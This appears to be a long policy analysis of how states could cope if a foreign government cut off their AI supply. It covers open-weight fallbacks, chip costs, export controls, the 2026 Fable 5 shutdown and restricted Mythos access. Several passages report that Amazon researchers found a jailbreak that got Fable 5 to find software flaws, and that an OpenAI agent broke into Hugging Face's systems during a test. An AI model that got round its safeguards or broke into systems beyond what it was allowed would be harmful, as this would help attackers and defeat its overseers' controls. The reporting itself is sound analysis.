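A model's weights are a fallback only for those with the computing power to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in groups called experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This saves much of the calculation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts. All 1.56 terabytes of weights therefore have to stay in the fast memory attached to the chips.

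vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a free program for running models, gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of AMD's MI355X or sixteen of Nvidia's older B200. The cloud company Hyperstack managed it with 32 H100 chips, which are older still and have less memory, at a rental price of $64 an hour. That comes to about $560,000 a year. K3.1 Pro should need about the same hardware, since it is a further-trained version of K3.

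This pays for one running copy of the model, which is enough for a trial but not for a whole ministry's use. vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several servers for real traffic, and Spheron, another cloud company, quotes advice published with the model to use 64 or more chips.

As a rough estimate, a whole government that wanted to run 100,000 agents at once would need 12,800 chips, assuming each group of 64 chips can serve 500 agents. The figure of 500 is a guess, and long tasks could lower it a lot. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each, the price Hyperstack charged for its old ones, would cost about $224 million a year, and newer chips would cost more. A current eight-chip server draws about 14 kilowatts, so the 1,600 servers would need about 22 megawatts before cooling. A rich country could afford this, but if it received an ultimatum on Monday with a Friday deadline, it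 couldn't order, house and connect 12,800 chips in time.

Renting chips in the week of a cutoff would also be difficult. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. If a cutoff hit many countries, they would all try to rent the same chips. American cloud companies also run many data centres abroad, and the government that had cut off the model could order them to refuse these customers. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a frontier developer can realistically control where they run models but can't train new ones at the leaders' pace. Even to control where it runs models, a country needs chips that are already on its territory and controlled by its government or its own firms.

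The government would need engineers too. vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program stores data to suit K3, and on the release date the model worked only with a ready-made software package and recent drivers. K3 also sometimes writes instructions to its tools in a format that its own software can't read, so users have to check each instruction and retry any that fail. Much of this engineering is free for anyone to copy, but somebody in the ministry has to be able to install it and repair it at night. Practice helps a lot; Hyperstack's copy, for example, was ready for requests eleven minutes after the company started the software. The ministry would also have to adapt its prompts and agents to the open model, as it would with any new supplier, but could do most of that in advance.

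Each task may then be cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On the tasks it shared with Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. But these figures use the prices that developers advertise for running the models on the developers' machines. A ministry with its own chips pays for them even when they are idle, so its cost per task depends on how much it uses them. If a copy of the model costs $64 an hour to run, each task costs 64 cents at 100 tasks an hour and $32 at two tasks an hour.

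Keeping the open model idle as a reserve would cost the ministry more than using it every day for simple work, such as sorting letters, and moving it to the most important cases after a cutoff. With daily use, staff would also know the model's weaknesses, and the ministry would find out early if something was broken. However, the letters would have to wait during a crisis.

Countries with very few chips could use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A tax office with a few good desktop computers could probably keep a small model running, but not an agent for every official.

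### When a lag matters

Whether three or six months is a serious handicap depends on how fast AI is improving. Let q be the quality of the fallback relative to the lost model, so that a fallback with q = 0.5 does half as much useful work for the same money. If useful capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

q = 2^(−lag / doubling time)

With a doubling time of 12 months, a six-month lag gives q = 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. With a doubling time of three months, the same lag gives q = 2^(−2), or 0.25. The formula for lost output can include this:

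output lost = 1 − (1 − s + s × q^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

As before, s is the share of spending on the lost input and σ is the ease of replacing it with other inputs. If there is no fallback, q is 0 and the formula matches the earlier one. If the fallback is as good as the lost model, q is 1 and the loss is zero. The table shows the losses when s is 0.5 and σ is 2.

| Lag of the fallback | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
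|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 25% |
| 6 months | 15% | 37.5% |
| 12 months | 25% | 47% |
| No fallback | 50% | 50% |

A model six months behind avoids most of the damage when progress is slow, but only a quarter of it when progress is fast. Because q depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, open-weight developers would have to shorten their lag from six months to six weeks to keep q the same if progress became four times as fast.

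Even a poor fallback helps a great deal when nothing else can replace the AI. In the earlier example of the first week after a cutoff (s = 0.1, σ = 1.1), the annual rate of loss was 65%. A fallback with q = 0.25 reduces it to 12%. The ministry would therefore benefit most from an open model in the early weeks, provided the model is already installed and tested and there are enough chips to run it.

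All this is an illustration, since nobody can measure useful capability well enough to say how often it doubles. Progress also comes in jumps. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. For that job, every older model had a q of zero, whether it was three months behind or twelve. For simple letters, even a very old model might do as well as the newest.

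### Threats to the supply of new open models

The best open models in late 2026 are Chinese, so a country that relies on them to withstand American pressure depends on decisions in Beijing. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech, and argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance these goals with openness.

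So far, developers have continued to release open-weight models, but more cautiously. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work. Z.ai later published them. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro after reducing its hacking ability. If other developers follow Moonshot, open models could stay close to the frontier on general tests but lack some of the skills a government would want for its own cyber defence.

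Developers could also stop releasing open models for financial reasons. Training a frontier model is expensive, and anyone can run an open one without paying its developer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because further investment depends on real revenue. A company that gives away its weights to win users could stop once it decides it has enough of them.

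The US government has considered restricting Chinese models but has mostly not done so. In June 2026, according to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the blacklist that had cut Huawei off, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed an Axios report that parts of the administration wanted a de facto ban on Chinese models (Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). By mid-October there was still no general ban, but some measures barred Chinese models from public purchasing (Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

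The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that a ban inside the United States wouldn't stop a ministry elsewhere from running a Chinese model, but it would make the fallback less convenient. American cloud companies might stop offering the model, and Washington could press allies to avoid it. This is partly why Woodward and Rogoyski call open-weight models a more politically exposed form of insurance than people commonly assume.

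American companies are also making it harder to copy their models' abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Zhou reports that Anthropic complained in October of industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude and added technical defences. If Chinese laboratories owe much of their speed to distillation, such defences would lengthen the lag. How much distillation has helped them is hard to establish, because the laboratories don't publish a full account of their training data.

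The chip shortage may be a more immediate problem. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next major model, expected in November, may be delayed to 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases may grow from six months to a year or more. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If nobody released a better open model, that gap would grow to about eight months after six months and about 14 months after a year.

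Amazon's Ergo offers some protection against all of these problems. It is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro, but a ministry's security service may find it easier to approve, and Washington can't recall the weights even though the developer is American. A ministry could keep both. None of the threats to supply would take away a model it already has, and a model that can process this year's tax returns should still do so in three years if somebody gives it the changes in the law.

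### Work that needs the best model

An open model may therefore be good enough for much of a government's work. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that such models will spread in repetitive automation, and a good deal of tax administration is work of that kind. Open models would have been a poor fallback in 2023, but they have improved a lot since then. When SemiAnalysis combined four tests into one score, Llama 2, an early open model, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a later set of tests, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

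Having a weaker model matters more if someone else is using the best one against the ministry's country. An exporter whose foreign rivals design products with a better AI can lose customers even if its own AI works as well as it did last year. Armed forces can also lose ground to opponents with better AI, as can cyber defenders, who have to find flaws before attackers do.

Cyber defence is the best-documented example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in presenting open rivals as dangerous, but Epoch AI's experiments support their view that the open-weight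 model GLM-5.3 is good at cyberattacks. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per browser version. After a cutoff, a government that relied on GLM-5.3 would be using the same model as any criminal with enough chips, and it would lose the head start that Mythos gave other defenders.

On the other hand, open models have already helped defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to the commentary on Kimi K3, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software. A ministry doesn't need the best model to install updates, and an open one could help it find the computers that need them.

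The tax ministry's fallback may also become inadequate as the ministry gives its main model harder work. Suppose the ministry keeps an open model that can do everything its main model did in 2026. By 2028 the main model is much better, and the ministry has given it harder cases and closed the office that used to handle them. The open model can still do the 2026 work, but not the harder cases. To avoid this, the ministry could give its main model only jobs that the fallback has passed a test on, and keep people for the rest.

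### Whether anyone would release AGI weights

The open-weight fallback depends on competition between AI companies. Moonshot and Z.ai can stay within a few months of the frontier because several companies are near it, and both have reason to publish weights to win users from the leaders. If a single project built AGI and pulled far ahead, the best open models might be years behind it. With a two-year lag and a three-month doubling time, q would be 0.004, and the loss would be almost as large as with no fallback.

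The leading project could publish its own weights, but it would have little reason to, because it would lose its income from selling access and its government would lose the leverage. Both could also cite real dangers, since nobody could withdraw the model from terrorists or hostile armies. Özcan and colleagues would allow the release of a powerful model only if its developer could show that the risks were manageable. That would be harder to show for AGI than for almost any other model.

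The laboratories that now publish weights might also refuse to publish an AGI's weights, even if one of them built it first. According to Maier, Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier in hacking, and it justified publishing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that closed models available for at least three months were still better at hacking. Under that policy, Moonshot wouldn't publish an AGI that was better at hacking than any model already on sale.

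Spies or a disloyal employee could still steal the weights, and if the weights were then made public, nobody could take them back. But a government would be unwise to plan on this, because it might not get a copy before a cutoff and might not have enough computing power to run a stolen AGI for the whole country. Older open models would still work and could keep simple services going while the country looked for another source of AGI.

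## Total cutoffs

In a total cutoff, a user, a country or the whole world loses all access to a service. The service may be one model, everything one provider sells, or everything sold by all the providers in one country. The more models a cutoff takes away, the more a fallback has to replace. The tax ministry could replace a single lost model the same evening, but if it lost every provider in the supplier's country, it would need a seller in another country or an open-weight model.

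The effect of a cutoff also depends on who else loses the service. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, Italians could get around the block by appearing to be abroad, which wouldn't have worked if OpenAI had shut ChatGPT down everywhere. But a worldwide cutoff doesn't put any one country behind its rivals, and it hurts the supplier's own citizens too, so a government seeking concessions from one country would normally try to cut off only that country. The US order of June 2026 took two models away from everyone, including Americans.

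### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI filters passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions on hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

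On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

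Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because a French engineer on a work visa in California was also a foreigner. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

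Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he gave no details (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

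Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If so, the order didn't keep that ability from China. But the government could still reasonably fear that someone would find a broader jailbreak, since Anthropic had written at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one after brief testing.

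Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated for two and a half weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the approved list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress mention the model's "continued unavailability" (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), so accounts that put its return on that day can't be right.

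Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that, as conditions for restoring access, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also added a filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. Users therefore got back a slightly more restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

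The order thus did win concessions, but from an American company. Washington doesn't seem to have asked any other government for anything.

Most users probably lost little. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that few institutions depended on the models, which were only days old. GitHub (2026), whose programming assistant offers Claude, suspended Fable 5 on 12 June but kept Opus 4.8 and two other Claude models, so its customers could return to the models they had used the week before. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses already using the new models in production had tasks interrupted. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), one American customer sued, claiming "existential" harm, though a plaintiff has reason to exaggerate the harm.

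The order shows how quickly a cutoff can happen and that it can reach allies without notice. It is a poor guide to how much damage a cutoff would do, because the old models kept running. Lutnick could have cut off Opus 4.8 too by naming it in the same letter.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and the bureau doesn't have to consult the public first. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that it also didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had earlier used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

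The department had no ready-made rule for AI models. It had stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule on model weights and, according to Pillsbury, had announced a plan to rescind it. Lutnick relied on two other powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A 2018 law allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation allows the bureau to require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it. But that regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for excluding Canadian civilians.

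Lawyers also doubt that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone uses Fable 5 from abroad, the weights stay on Anthropic's machines. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no source code or technology changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power.

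The rules for foreigners inside the United States are stricter. If a company releases controlled technology to one of them, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 doesn't release the technology behind it. The essay compares the model to a finished computer program. Under the regulation, giving a foreigner the finished program doesn't count as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

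The government could reply that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of technology. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them.

Legion LegalTech, a customer, challenged the order in a federal court on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Foreign customers can't rely much on the legal doubts, because a provider facing criminal penalties will obey an order before contesting it. Courts are also slow. The district court in California took until late August to strike down part of the Pentagon's February action against Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit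 the dissemination of the models".

### Where the switch can sit

A provider can cut off a user's account within minutes. But to exclude only one group, it has to know who belongs to that group, and Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check nationality. If providers adopt such checks, a future order could exclude foreigners while Americans keep their access. A cutoff would then do less harm to the United States, so Washington could threaten one more easily.

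Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. This did not protect them in June, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the platforms lost the models at the same time. It may have prolonged the wait, since Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised only to restore access through the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A platform can also cut off a customer on its own, as Microsoft did with Nayara.

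The government uses the export licence to make supply illegal, and the provider and the platforms then carry out the cutoff.

Controls on hardware work more slowly. According to Greenberg Traurig, a US rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company will use them outside China. Such a rule stops new deliveries, but chips already in place keep running. A state with enough of them could run an open-weight model for years, although it would struggle to replace broken chips or add more.

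Some governments want AI companies to put servers on their soil. Local servers keep working if an undersea cable breaks and can make local data protection law easier to apply, but they don't free a closed model from foreign jurisdiction. Abdillahi explains that American export controls generally attach to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. The June order even covered transfers of the models within a single foreign country, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

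Suppose an American company runs a model for a foreign tax ministry in a data centre across the street from the ministry. The company keeps the weights encrypted, and its staff hold the keys. If the US government orders the company to stop, managers in California can shut the model down remotely. The foreign government could make the shutdown a crime and send police to guard the building, but the managers would still face prosecution at home if they disobeyed the US order. Even if the police captured a running copy, the ministry would have to operate it without the company's engineers and would never get another update. The ministry could avoid most of these problems with a contract that gave it the weights and the keys, but the US government could forbid the company to sign one.

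### A state that loses its AGI

Suppose a mid-sized state has used foreign AGI for ten years in its tax office, hospitals and network defence, and the supplier's government orders all its companies to stop serving that state. The state has stored an open-weight model but has enough chips for only a tenth of the work. No state has been through this, so most of what would happen inside its institutions is conjecture, but the events of 2026 provide evidence on how fast the service would stop and how long a replacement would take.

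The service could stop within hours, as it did in June, and agents would leave tasks half finished. The rest of this account of the first day is guesswork. The tax office would need to find out which refunds its agents had already paid, to avoid paying anyone twice, but it could otherwise close for the weekend without much harm. Hospitals would have to keep treating patients, but if AGI had been planning the operations, reading the scans and checking the prescriptions, doctors and nurses would have to postpone whatever could wait.

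Network defence might suffer most that weekend. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from security companies that AI has cut the time it takes to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. If the government gets 200 alerts a day and each takes three hours to investigate by hand, it needs 75 analysts working eight-hour days. With ten analysts, it would have to ignore nearly nine alerts in ten. Attackers would still have open models. Axios reports that losing the models in June weakened the cyber defences of allied countries, but it gives no example of an attack that succeeded as a result.

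During the first month, the government would have to ration the chips, and would probably give them to hospitals and network defence, leaving the tax office to its remaining officials. If the office used to settle 20,000 cases a day and those officials could settle 4,000, a backlog of 336,000 cases would build up in 21 working days. The state would still collect most of its revenue, because employers deduct income tax from wages and shops collect sales tax without waiting for a decision from the tax office. But refunds would be late, and more people might cheat once they realised nobody was checking.

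If the service returned after a month, the tax office could clear its backlog quickly by renting more agents than usual, provided the supplier had spare computing power. The hospitals couldn't rent more surgeons, so patients whose operations they had postponed would still be competing with new patients for surgery months after the cutoff ended.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, are a rough precedent for this first month. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. An AGI cutoff would leave the state's data intact, which should make recovery easier. But Costa Rica's officials had been doing their own work until the attack, whereas many of the imagined state's officials would have retired.

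The evidence about the rest of the year is better. The Pentagon's move away from Claude took about seven months, and a state that found another AGI seller might need about as long. Its services would then recover mainly in the second half of the year. Without another seller, the state would have to rely on its open model and train people. At 100 recruits a year, as in the earlier example, the tax office would be short of staff for years. Nobody knows how much of their old skill the remaining officials would regain.

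The formula for lost output gives a rough total for a year-long cutoff. Suppose AGI accounts for a tenth of spending on these services and becomes easier to replace over the year, so that σ is 1.1 in the first month, 1.3 in the next five months and 2 in the last six. The loss falls from 65% of output to 30% and then 10%, and totals about 23% of a year's output. The values of σ are guesses, but with these numbers the first month accounts for only about a quarter of the year's loss. A 19-day cutoff, the length of the one in June, would cause about a seventh of the year's loss.

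### The pace compared with SWIFT

Losing SWIFT was just as sudden for the Russian banks, but their customers' trade fell far less than the banks' payments did. Importers could sell the goods they had in stock, and some could pay through another bank. A hospital or tax office that relied on AGI to make decisions couldn't stockpile them, so losing AGI would probably affect its work within hours.

Russia's imports from the West had not recovered after nearly two years, partly because foreign banks had to agree to any new way of paying. After an AGI cutoff, a state with a second AGI seller would need only that seller's agreement and could largely recover within a year, but a state without one might recover more slowly than Russia.

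The targets also had different amounts of warning. Iran's banks had about a month's warning in 2012 and six months' in 2018. Anthropic's customers had none, but nobody was trying to extract anything from them. A government that wants a concession has to leave time for an answer, so its target would probably get at least a few days.

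## Partial cutoffs

A supplier could use those few days to show that it is serious by imposing a partial cutoff, an open restriction that leaves some access in place. On Monday it could limit the tax ministry to last year's model, and on Tuesday halve the number of agents the ministry may run, while promising to restore both if parliament drops the tax. The ministry would know that its service had got worse, though it may not know the real reason.

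### Five ways to limit access

AI companies already restrict access in at least five ways, mostly for safety or commercial reasons.

- By user. American AI companies officially don't serve users in China. Many Chinese researchers get in anyway through proxies abroad, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*.
- By version. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, as Techzine reports.
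- By task. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced in October, that give approved security professionals fewer blocks on hacking requests. Other customers get the same Claude Opus 5.5 with more blocks.
- By volume or speed. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of its GPT-5.6 model, producing up to 750 tokens a second, only to selected customers until it had more capacity (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the details). This was an ordinary commercial limit, but a provider could slow down a ministry in the same way.
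- By delay. OpenAI also made most customers wait 13 days for GPT-5.6 because the US government had asked it to.

### Mythos Preview and the governments left out

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

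Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, and Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The UK's AI Security Institute also got access, but most governments and central banks did not, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

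Within ten days, three large Indian payment companies that had been left out were pressing Anthropic to let them test their own systems with the model (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)). Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access, because otherwise those with it would gain an unfair advantage over competitors (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)).

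Japan got access through its government. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, raised the matter with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who told her in May that it would take about two weeks. On 2 June, nearly three weeks later, she announced that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions could use the model. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she describes Anthropic as nominally a private company but says the government is "taking a leading role". Bessent's part in the decision drew complaints from European capitals, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*.

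The EU waited longer. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission demanding access for ENISA, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The Commission said it would use its powers under the AI Act, which it could enforce from August, if it had to (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the US export order had intervened and ENISA still had nothing to test (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after the original announcement, whereas it got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

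Anthropic wasn't entirely free to choose who was on the list. In the spring the White House objected to its plan to add about 70 companies (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). It had security concerns, and it also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that computing power "is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government and others, it announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

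Like India during the Kargil war, the excluded governments hadn't lost anything they already used. But a defender who gets a new hacking tool late has less time to fix flaws before attackers get something similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If so, the April partners had 8 to 14 months to prepare, and ENISA had 3 to 9.

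### Thirteen days of approved customers

The US government intervened before GPT-5.6 launched. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. No American AI company had received such a request before a release. OpenAI began the next day with about 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave its opinion on them (Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

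A US government testing centre then examined the model, and the administration lifted the limit in early July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Customers could use the older GPT-5.5 in the meantime, so few can have lost much. Even if useful capability doubled every three months, a model 13 days behind would do about 91% as much work as the new one.

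OpenAI agreed to the limit without a formal order, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse these requests. OpenAI received its request two weeks after Washington had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, so it could see what might happen if it refused. The think tank can't show that this was why OpenAI complied, but the explanation is plausible.

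For foreign users, the lack of published rules may matter more than the 13 days, because a foreign government can't look up what would keep its country on the approved list. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the government had published no criteria for approving customers and offered no appeal. In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing new models but kept it secret. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

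### Three tiers of countries

The most systematic plan for partial access was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It mainly covered advanced chips and sorted countries into three tiers (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025), including Japan, Germany and France. The bottom tier consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, which could expect almost no chips.

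All other countries were in the middle tier, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The quotas counted total processing power (ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*). A middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 leading chips through 2027, though approved companies could get more. Its government could still have used American models over the internet, but would have had trouble building enough data centres to run a large fallback of its own.

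The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the strongest closed models. It exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Withholding the exempted models would have achieved little, since anyone could download an open model that was as good. The threshold would have risen whenever a better open model appeared.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule effective immediately but gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026)). The tiers therefore never operated, although the government did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according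 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Washington still treats countries differently when it licenses chips. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group and created a process for approving individual buyers there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the country's defence partnership with the United States and its promises to protect American technology. In November the bureau added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared buyers there would divert them.

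### Weakened encryption in the 1990s

American companies have sold weaker technology abroad before. In the 1990s, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies that wanted foreign customers often shipped a weakened version, according to the Atlantic Council. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American edition and 40-bit keys in its international edition.

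A key is a string of ones and zeros that unlocks a message. An attacker who tries every possible key needs up to 2 guesses for a one-bit key, 4 for a two-bit key and 2^n for an n-bit key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

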